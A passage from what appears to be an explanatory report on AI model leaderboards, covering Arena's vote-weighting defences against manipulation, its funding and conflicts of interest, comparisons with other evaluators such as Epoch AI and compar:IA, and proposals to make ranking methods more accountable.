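where r is the model's rank and b, between 0 and 1, controls how strong the effect is. At b = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry method. At b = 0.75, which they found to be the best compromise, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts for about a third as much. This makes it harder to shift the ranking by adding weak models.

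In their tests, the new formula cut the largest gain through extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Even with the other defences, a site would struggle to catch a group that spread its dishonest votes over many accounts, or a person who cheated only now and then. The new weights also change the ranking when nobody is cheating, so adopting them would change the default that visitors see.

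## Who pays the organisations that rank AI models, and who checks them?

Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. Its staff also choose the formula, the filters and the default view, and no outside body is known to approve those choices. Other evaluators have different funding sources, but each has some tie to a company or government with an interest in the ranking.

### From student project to company

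LMSYS and a computing lab at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023 as an open-source project. Two doctoral students, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, led the work with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded the software company Databricks. Zhang (2026) reports in *LMArena*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, that the project ran on volunteers' time, academic funding and sponsorship. Its sponsors included the venture capital firms a16z and Lightspeed, which later bought shares.

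LMArena's founders turned the project into a company in April 2025. The company said then that it hadn't fully worked out how to make money, but it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations. It has since raised $450 million in three rounds.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | a16z, UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
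| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the first valuation, LMArena (2026) announced the second, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the third. The University of California, where Arena began, also has a financial stake in it through UC Investments, which manages the university's money.

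Several of these investors also own shares in companies that Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures was one of OpenAI's earliest backers, Lightspeed led a 2025 funding round for Anthropic, and a16z led one for the French developer Mistral in 2023. A high rank for one of those companies could help its investor by promoting the company and drawing attention to Arena. There is no sign that an investor has tried to influence a ranking.

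Arena's income grew quickly once it had a product to sell. Its annualised revenue, which is recent income scaled up to a full year, was $30 million around the time of the January round. By late June it had reached $100 million, or about $8.3 million a month, as Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months*. It could also fall quickly. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Angelopoulos acknowledges that the income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring.

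The January investors valued Arena at about 57 times its annualised revenue, and the October investors valued it at up to 31 times. These valuations make sense only if sales keep growing. Zhang argues that the easiest way for Arena to become profitable is to sell tools and data to the labs whose models it ranks, and that this could push it to favour large customers.

### What the labs buy

TestingCatalog reports that LMArena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025. Customers get detailed reports based on LMArena users' votes, samples of the underlying feedback to check the results, and guaranteed delivery dates. LMArena sells the service to AI developers and to other businesses choosing a model. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts their tests use.

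This pricing gives Arena a reason to welcome more testing, whichever model wins. At 3,000 votes per variant, a developer that tests 27 variants uses 81,000 votes. If Arena charges for all of them, a strict limit on private variants would reduce its revenue. But it can't have allowed private testing in order to sell it, because LMArena began such tests in March 2024, a year before it became a company. It is also unclear whether developers now pay for every private test, since the current testing policy doesn't mention fees.

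The policy limits the share of battles used for private testing. Arena promises that every battle will include at least one publicly available model, and that at least 20% of battles will be between public models only. Unreleased models could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles. The actual share is probably much lower, but Arena doesn't give it in the policy.

When Arena tests an unreleased model, it also shares conversation data with the developer, after using software to remove personal details. Arena tells users that it may share their conversations in public research datasets and private evaluations. Zhang reports that the company commits to releasing up to 20% of its preference data and keeps the rest for commercial products. Users supply this data unpaid, in return for free use of models they would otherwise have to pay for.

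Arena also pays developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each time their models answer a visitor, so its costs rise with its popularity. A large developer is therefore Arena's supplier and possibly its customer, while also competing in its ranking. It could put pressure on Arena by raising its prices or withdrawing a model, even if it had never bought an evaluation.

### The pledge and the people behind it

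Arena has pledged neutrality several times. When the company was founded, it promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any developer. When it launched AI Evaluations, it added that it would rank every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to reserve a sizable share of its testing for public and open-source models, keep important datasets public, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models.

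Using one method for every model rules out the crudest favouritism, such as adding 10 points to a customer's score. But a ranking company could fully keep Arena's pledge and still choose the method that suited its best customer. That choice can change a model's rank. Style control applies the same formula to every model, yet in June 2025 it moved a DeepSeek model from third place to sixth.

Little is public about who could stop that. Lightspeed's *Arena* lists Stoica as chairman, and Felicis announced that one of its partners, Peter Deng, would join the board as an observer, a role that normally carries no vote. No independent advisory body, written conflict-of-interest rule or outside audit of the rankings is publicly known. Arena's public log of method changes doesn't name the people who decide on them. Developers and users can send objections to Arena by email or through the code-sharing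 site GitHub, and Arena's own staff read them.

Arena pays for some outside scrutiny. In early 2026 it began offering academics up to $50,000 per project for research on AI evaluation, including work that "rigorously examines existing approaches", and it may give them access to its data. This could produce useful criticism, but the programme differs from an audit because Arena selects the projects and sets the terms for access. The most thorough outside examination so far, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, came largely from employees of Cohere, whose models Arena ranks.

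### Three other ways to pay for a ranking

Arena's main rivals and counterparts have different sources of money, but in each case the organisation that runs the ranking also sets the method.

| Organisation | Where the money comes from | Who sets the method | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Investors; fees from developers and other businesses | Its staff | Rankings, ranking code, a fraction of the votes |
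| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions; paid benchmarking; investors | Its staff | Scores, weights and methods; some tests stay private |
| Scale AI | Sales of data and AI services; investors, chiefly Meta | Its staff | Rankings and a technical report |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work | Its staff | Scores and methods; most FrontierMath problems stay private |
| compar:IA | The French state | A government team | Rankings, method, code, conversations and votes |

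None of the five is known to offer a developer a formal appeal to anyone outside the organisation.

Artificial Analysis sells research subscriptions to businesses and runs private tests for companies, including AI developers. Its founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, have said that nobody can pay for a place on the public site. This is close to Arena's position, except that Artificial Analysis doesn't depend on volunteers. It does depend on developers for early access to models. In autumn 2026 it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon before most people could use them. An evaluator that loses early access publishes results later than its rivals, so evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with developers even if developers pay them nothing.

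Scale AI has the most obvious tie to one developer. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company, valuing it at about $29 billion, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Three months later Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking that covers Meta's competitors. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid but get free access to expensive models.

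Scale had a second interest in the result because it sells training data to AI developers. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts Scale's annualised revenue at $1.5 billion, 15 times Arena's. A ranking that exposes a model's weakness could help Scale sell the data to fix it. Even so, an OpenAI model topped its first style-adjusted list, and a Google model topped the unadjusted one. That is mildly reassuring, but Meta's models at the time were too weak to have plausibly ranked first anyway.

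Epoch AI is a nonprofit whose largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Much of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

Epoch's best-known conflict of interest concerned OpenAI. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch didn't disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

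Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch has since withheld the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI, so it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the rest.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so Epoch's result didn't show that OpenAI's figure was false. The funding arrangement was a serious conflict of interest, but in this case Epoch published a result that was awkward for OpenAI, its funder.

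### compar:IA, a ranking run by a government

In France, by contrast, the Ministry of Culture launched compar:IA in October 2024 with DINUM, the state's digital directorate. Most public data on what people like in chatbot answers is in English, and the ministry wanted more in French. It also wanted to teach people that there are many models to choose from and that running them uses energy.

The site collects votes much as Arena does. Users can also label individual answers, for example as useful or incorrect. When the site reveals the models' names, it also shows their size and an estimate of the energy they used. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French.

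That is a small fraction of the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text list of November 2026. *What Wins a Vote?*, the analysis of compar:IA's data described earlier, covers 116 models. If compar:IA's votes were spread evenly over them, each model would have about 4,300, enough to measure its win rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 10 Arena points in either direction. The government's ranking can therefore separate good models from poor ones but can't reliably order close rivals.

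For its first year, compar:IA had no ranking. It published one in early November 2025, with help from PEReN, a government office that provides technical expertise on digital regulation. The team used the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena does. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the Paris company Mistral, came first, ahead of every listed model from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Many people on social media mocked the ranking. A French government website had put a French company's model first, above models that most international rankings placed well ahead of it, and some commenters accused the government of promoting a national champion. The compar:IA team had said that the ranking was neither an official recommendation nor an assessment of technical performance. It reflected the preferences of the site's users, who may like an answer that is wrong. These caveats were accurate, but most people who shared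 a picture of the top ten left them out.

The result has several innocent explanations. Mistral's models may write particularly good French, which a ranking based on French conversations should reward. The site's users also differ from Arena's. Style probably helped too, since Mistral Large fell when *What Wins a Vote?* adjusted for style. That doesn't show how far Mistral Medium 3.1 would have fallen.

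The suspicion had some basis, though. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, owns a stake in Mistral, and ministers have often presented the company as proof that Europe can compete in AI. So the French state had a financial and a political interest in the winner. There is no evidence that this affected the ranking.

Because the site was publicly owned, ministry officials had to make the choices that Arena's founders make for their own leaderboard. However impartial they were, they had to decide which models to include, whether to adjust for style, how to treat ties, and whether energy use should affect a model's rank or only be shown beside it. Ranking by energy use would have produced a different winner and suited the site's educational purpose rather well.

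Public ownership can change how easily outsiders can examine a decision. The team releases its conversations and votes under an open licence, so *What Wins a Vote?* could recalculate the ratings with a style adjustment. French citizens can also request administrative documents, and members of parliament can question the minister. Arena's users have no comparable rights. These protections come from openness and public law, however, and a government that kept its leaderboard's votes secret would be barely easier to check than a company.

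### When does a conflict of interest become bias?

An organisation has a conflict of interest when it could gain by giving a less honest result. Arena plainly has one, because some of the companies it ranks can pay it. Showing bias, meaning that the results are actually skewed, needs separate evidence, such as an internal message about a customer or a pattern of rule changes that help the companies that pay.

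No source shows that Arena, or any of the other four organisations, chose a default to favour a paying customer. In Arena's case, the timing is evidence against it, because Arena had made the style-adjusted list the default by 26 August 2025 and launched its paid service three weeks after that date. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Arena had said in April that it expected AI companies to become customers.

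Arena had paying customers when it decided, in July 2026, to leave the factuality setting off by default. Judging by how the models moved in Arena's own tests, this may have suited Anthropic and Google better than OpenAI. But Zhang names all three among the labs that Arena serves, so the decision didn't favour Arena's customers as a group.

A proper test would compare how each rule change affected customers and non-customers. Suppose a researcher examined nine changes, and each was equally likely to help either group. Seven or more would favour customers about 9% of the time, and eight or more about 2% of the time. With so few changes, only a very lopsided pattern would be distinguishable from chance. The researcher would also need to know who the customers are and how much they spend, and Arena is not known to have published this.

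Even that test could miss a bias towards large developers as a group. If every leading lab is a customer, payment can't explain why one ranks above another. But it might still explain a rule, such as generous limits on private testing, that helps all of them and puts a university team at a disadvantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* presents evidence that a few developers had "disproportionate access to data and testing", but this was before Arena had a paid service, so it isn't evidence that they bought that access.

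### Can an evaluator's reputation protect its readers?

Arena replies that cheating would ruin its business. LMArena wrote in April 2025 that neutrality and users' trust would always be "essential to the success of our business", and that it would choose to stay neutral anyway. The company also argues that selling a rank would destroy the platform's value, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

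This is a good argument about the private reports. A developer that pays to find out why its model is bad at Spanish gains nothing from being told that the model's Spanish is excellent. Arena's customers also compete with one another, so if it secretly helped Google, it would risk losing OpenAI and Anthropic.

The public ranking is different because a developer may prefer a flattering result there, and because readers can't easily tell a biased choice from an honest one. Suppose favouring a customer would bring in an extra $5 million and exposure would cost Arena its entire $100 million in annual revenue. Cheating would then pay only if the chance of exposure were below 5%. The chance might well be higher than that for an invented score, since staff could talk and outsiders could notice that the votes don't match it. But it could be close to zero for a choice between two reasonable defaults,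 because Arena could defend either one in public.

Credit-rating agencies relied on the same argument about reputation for decades. They take fees from the companies and banks whose debt they rate, and they said their business would collapse if investors stopped trusting them. Yet before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed, and the largest agencies are still in business. An evaluator can therefore need its readers' trust and still let them down. Arena's case is less severe, because a business that picks the second-best chatbot loses far less than an investor who buys bad debt.

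## What would make the choice of default more accountable?

A leaderboard's operator is accountable for its default if outsiders can see what it chose and why, compare the result with the alternatives, and get mistakes corrected. Various proposals would give readers more control over the ranking, require developers to disclose more about their entries, or hold operators to rules when they test models and change methods.

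### Let readers set the weights

A default matters less if readers can build their own rankings. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed a tool for this in *Who Defines "Best"?*, using the 135,634 votes in Arena's public dataset from April to July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics, such as solving algebra questions, and grouped those into 53 broader categories.

About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI, so an overall ranking leans towards programmers' needs. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there". The models often gave nearly identical replies to these, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

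In some categories the order of the models was close to the overall order, and in others it was quite different.

| Category of prompt | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | Over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web pages and interfaces | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company that wanted a model to clean up its sales records could have read the overall list and ruled out some of the best candidates.

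MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Its win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors above its win rate elsewhere. Comparing 53 models across 53 categories gives about 2,800 such gaps, and if they were all due to luck, the largest should be a little under four standard errors. MiniMax-M1's strength in mathematics is therefore almost certainly real.

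The tool works as follows:

1. The reader picks categories from a tree and can open real prompts to check that a category fits.
2. The reader removes irrelevant topics and can give important categories double weight.
3. The tool recalculates the ranking at once and shows each model's win rate in each chosen category.
4. The reader can click on a result to see the prompts behind it.

Ten people with experience of building or assessing AI models tried the tool in 45-minute sessions. Each used it to choose from ten models for a task, such as running a shop's customer-service chat. One participant had considered Claude Opus the best model, but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories they had selected. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary list and didn't measure whether the chosen models worked well afterwards, so it shows that experienced people can use the tool but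 not that it helps them choose better.

Narrow categories also contain few votes. If the votes were evenly spread, each model would have about 70 decided battles in each of the 53 categories, enough to measure its win rate to within about 12 percentage points, but only about nine in each of the 400 topics. One participant saw that a Kimi model had won 100% of its battles in a maths-education category and ignored the result because the sample was so small, but a less careful reader might have chosen that model.

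Jung and colleagues warn that readers may choose weights that reflect a narrow aim or their organisation's biases. Their tool also ranks by win rate alone, which can reward wrong answers. They had two AI models check the answers to maths questions. When only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time.

No major leaderboard is known to have adopted the tool. Arena publishes lists by category, and Artificial Analysis publishes indexes for particular professions, but the operator decides what goes into each one. Official guidance in the United States is moving towards customised tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, that would help organisations build their own evaluations.

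The tool still has to open with some set of weights, and giving every category equal weight is as much a choice as counting every prompt once. Many visitors would never change the weights. They might gain more from a better default list than from adjustable weights, for example a list that follows the rule in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* for including a large minority's favourite.

### Make entries declare their configuration

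Adjustable weights are little help if the entries themselves aren't comparable. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose that every entry on an agent leaderboard state the agent's setup as well as the model's name. They would add five columns:

- **Architecture:** whether, for example, one agent does the whole job or a supervisor hands parts of it to specialists.
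- **Reasoning mode:** off, on or adaptive.
- **Retrieval:** how the agent looks up information.
- **Prompt constraints:** how tightly the instructions restrict the agent.
- **Verifier:** whether anything checks the agent's conclusion, its steps or both.

The evidence comes from 14 unpublished studies that extended one benchmark for industrial maintenance. Three of the results show how much the setup can matter.

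| Change to the setup | Gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A different way of organising the agent's steps | Pass rate rose from 43.2% to 55.5% | Not given |
| Extended reasoning switched on | Score for clarity rose from 61% to 92% | 21.5% more time, and no better at retrieving data |
| Searching in several steps instead of one | Accuracy rose from 50–68% to about 90% | 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens |

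A leaderboard that listed only model names would credit the model with all of these gains.

Arena and Artificial Analysis already put the reasoning effort, and sometimes the harness, in an entry's name, so the proposal extends an existing practice. But the proposal doesn't settle which configuration should appear first. The options Patel and colleagues list for the last four columns alone allow 144 combinations per model. Nobody would test them all, and a developer could try many and submit the one that scored highest by luck.

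Current reporting falls short of much simpler standards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

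Reuel and colleagues built a public site that collects these details automatically, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. For a result such as GPT-5's score of 0.994 on a maths benchmark, the site lists the family of tests, the collection that includes the test, the exact benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. A similar entry for an Arena rank might read "Arena, text, overall, style control on, 22 November 2026". It would have supplied the style setting and date that two newsletters left out when they reported GPT-5's first place in August 2025. But the site can't recover details that an evaluator never published.

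### Choose the ranking that predicts best

Disclosure shows readers what an operator chose, but they also need some way to judge whether it chose well. Patel and colleagues suggest judging a ranking by its predictive validity, meaning how closely its order matches the order on new tasks. They propose ranking each configuration by

PV = α × mean score − β × instability of rank on new tasks − γ × spread of scores across tasks

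An agent with a slightly lower average could therefore overtake one whose rank varied widely between kinds of task. The operator would choose the values of α, β and γ that make the ranking on familiar tasks best predict the ranking on unfamiliar ones.

A competition with 149 teams shows why this might be needed. In the planning contest, the correlation between the public ranking and a later ranking on hidden tasks was 0.69, based on 20 teams. In the execution contest it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. The public ranking was a fair guide to the hidden ranking in planning, but the execution data are too limited to support much of a conclusion.

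Patel and colleagues haven't yet tested their formula, and all their evidence comes from industrial maintenance. The formula would also leave the operator with the important decision of which new tasks to use. Still, if the operator justified a default by saying that its order best predicted results on the following month's tasks, outsiders could check that claim.

### Limit private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed five reforms to Arena in 2025. The table compares them with the policy that Arena updated on 30 April 2026.

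| Proposed reform | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permanently publish the scores of all tested variants | Only the developer sees the results of private tests, and it can withdraw a model during testing |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Several variants allowed, within the system's capacity; no fixed cap |
| Retire the weakest 30% of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models separately | Arena may retire models for reasons such as age or price; no rule on balance |
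| Favour the pairings that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every model that has stopped appearing | Public list of models retired from battles |

Arena has come closest to adopting the last reform. Whether it has adopted the reform in full depends on whether the list includes models that still appear, but rarely.

A cap on the number of variants a developer can test would reduce how much it can gain by luck. After 3,000 votes per variant, the best of three equally good variants scores on average about 5 Arena points above its true level, compared with 13 for the best of 27. But a developer limited to three variants at a time could still test 27 in nine batches. The paper's final recommendations instead include a cap on variants per model launch, which would prevent this.

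Publishing every private score would let outsiders see how many attempts a developer had made, but it wouldn't by itself remove the luck from the winning score. Some companies might also stop testing unfinished models if rivals could see the poor results.

A less obvious drawback of the retirement rule is that it would have made the list less precise, though fairer. Applied once to the 243 models in the study, the rule would have retired about 73 and kept 170, whereas Arena had kept only 38 in regular use. If Arena had spread the same number of votes evenly over 170 models, each would have received less than a quarter as many, and the margins of error would have roughly doubled.

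The sampling rule comes from Arena's own researchers, who published it in 2024. It sets the chance of choosing a pair of models in proportion to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here v is the estimated variance of the pair's results and n is the number of battles between the two models. The formula measures how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. If v is the same, a pair with 100 battles is about 31 times as likely to be selected as a pair with 1,000.

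Arena says that its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. That addresses the concern about scores, but the developer of a model that appears more often still gets more prompts. The paper also recommended that Arena regularly report how often it shows each model, which Arena doesn't promise to do in its 2026 policy.

### Set rules for changing a method

An operator could adopt all five reforms and still change its default without notice or explanation. To prevent that, it could announce changes in advance, publish its reasons, show the old and new rankings side by side for a time, and let outsiders review the decision. Some of this already happens. LMSYS published before-and-after ranks when it introduced style control, and Arena explains many later changes in its changelog.

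*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is government guidance from NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes and agencies from nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to judge every model's answers by the same criteria and, when they refine a test procedure, to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Leaderboard operators who followed this advice would publish something close to the rankings before and after each change.

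But the guidance covers tests that software grades, not Arena's votes, and it leaves out how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft that does have a section on analysing and reporting results, though following it would be voluntary. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds that evaluators should explain why they developed a test, so readers can judge whether its measures and data suit that purpose. None of these documents is known to require advance notice of a new default.

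Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the launch of a network of independent evaluators and a new standard for their work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forum's minimum conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal of people with conflicts of interest. Such rules make it harder for a developer to buy a good score, but they have less bearing on defaults. Arena reportedly charges by the amount of testing, whatever the result, so it could probably satisfy a rule on pay and still choose its default in private.

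Dave and colleagues point to clinical trials and aviation as fields with stronger rules on disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. Researchers who run a clinical trial commonly register its main outcome before they see the data, so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. A leaderboard operator could publish its criterion for a new default before it calculates the new ranking. This would be less convincing than in medicine, because Arena already has the votes and can privately calculate who would gain, but an outside reviewer could at least ask whether it had.

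Outsiders also need a way to object. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends that developers who report test results provide a form for challenges, name the team that will answer, and publish criteria and deadlines for its decisions. If a challenge succeeds, the developer should correct the report or test again. A leaderboard could adopt the same procedure. Arena's policy invites feedback but doesn't set a deadline for a reply.

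Two proposals would go further. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that independent organisations run every benchmark that developers report when they release a model. No single funder would dominate such an organisation, and AI companies would have no seats on its board. *The Benchmark Trap* says regulators should provide places where the people affected can debate and contest evaluation decisions. Public debate makes sense for a lasting choice, such as whether to adjust for style, but it is too slow for a filter against cheating.

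Reviewers should also check what a change does once it takes effect. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks. Replacing public benchmarks with private ones brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened the gap on a few. They present the simulation only as a source of hypotheses, and it can't show that this would happen in the real market, but it does show how a sensible reform could have mixed results.

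### Don't most readers want one answer?

One of the eight researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed didn't know what the columns on a benchmark leaderboard meant, so offering 53 rankings wouldn't have helped. But seven of them wanted leaderboards to show cost more clearly. A single list with prices beside it might serve these researchers better than a page full of sliders.

Patel and colleagues would put a small ranking at the top, followed by a chart of cost against performance, then detailed results and margins of error. Reuel and colleagues offer separate views for researchers and policymakers. Both designs keep a simple first page, so the choice of default still matters. The operator can print the category, adjustment and date in the heading, where screenshots are likely to include them.

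### What if every developer can claim a win?

More rankings give developers more chances to advertise a first-place finish. If ten models were equally good and the rankings were independent, each model would have a 41% chance of leading at least one of five rankings and an 88% chance of leading at least one of 20. Real categories overlap, so the true chances are lower. Still, six models led at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index in October 2026.

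A leaderboard operator could reserve "first on our leaderboard" for the default list and require developers to name the category and settings in any other claim. Arena's 2026 policy has no rule on how developers advertise their ranks. Developers could still advertise narrow results, which can be more useful than broad ones. A company building a maths tutor would have learned more from MiniMax-M1's first place in mathematics than from its 19th place overall, but the claim of first place becomes misleading when the developer drops the words "in mathematics".

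### Can scores stay comparable when methods change?

Artificial Analysis gives each revision of its index a version number, so readers can see that they shouldn't compare old scores with new ones. No formula could convert old scores into new ones, because Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied under version 4.3 but seven points apart under version 5.

Readers can make a fair comparison only if the operator scores the same models under both versions. This is easy for a vote-based ranking, because the operator can apply both formulas to the same votes. For a benchmark index, the operator has to keep running new models through old tests, which costs money and reveals little once the best models get nearly everything right.

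Another option is to release changes only on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, with an exception for urgent repairs. Readers would know when to expect a new method, and developers would have no reason to suspect the operator of timing it around a launch. A date set months in advance would have removed any such suspicion about the Intelligence Index revision that came one day after the report on GPT-6 Astra. But other known flaws would stay in the scores for months, and some tests would become too easy before the operator replaced them.
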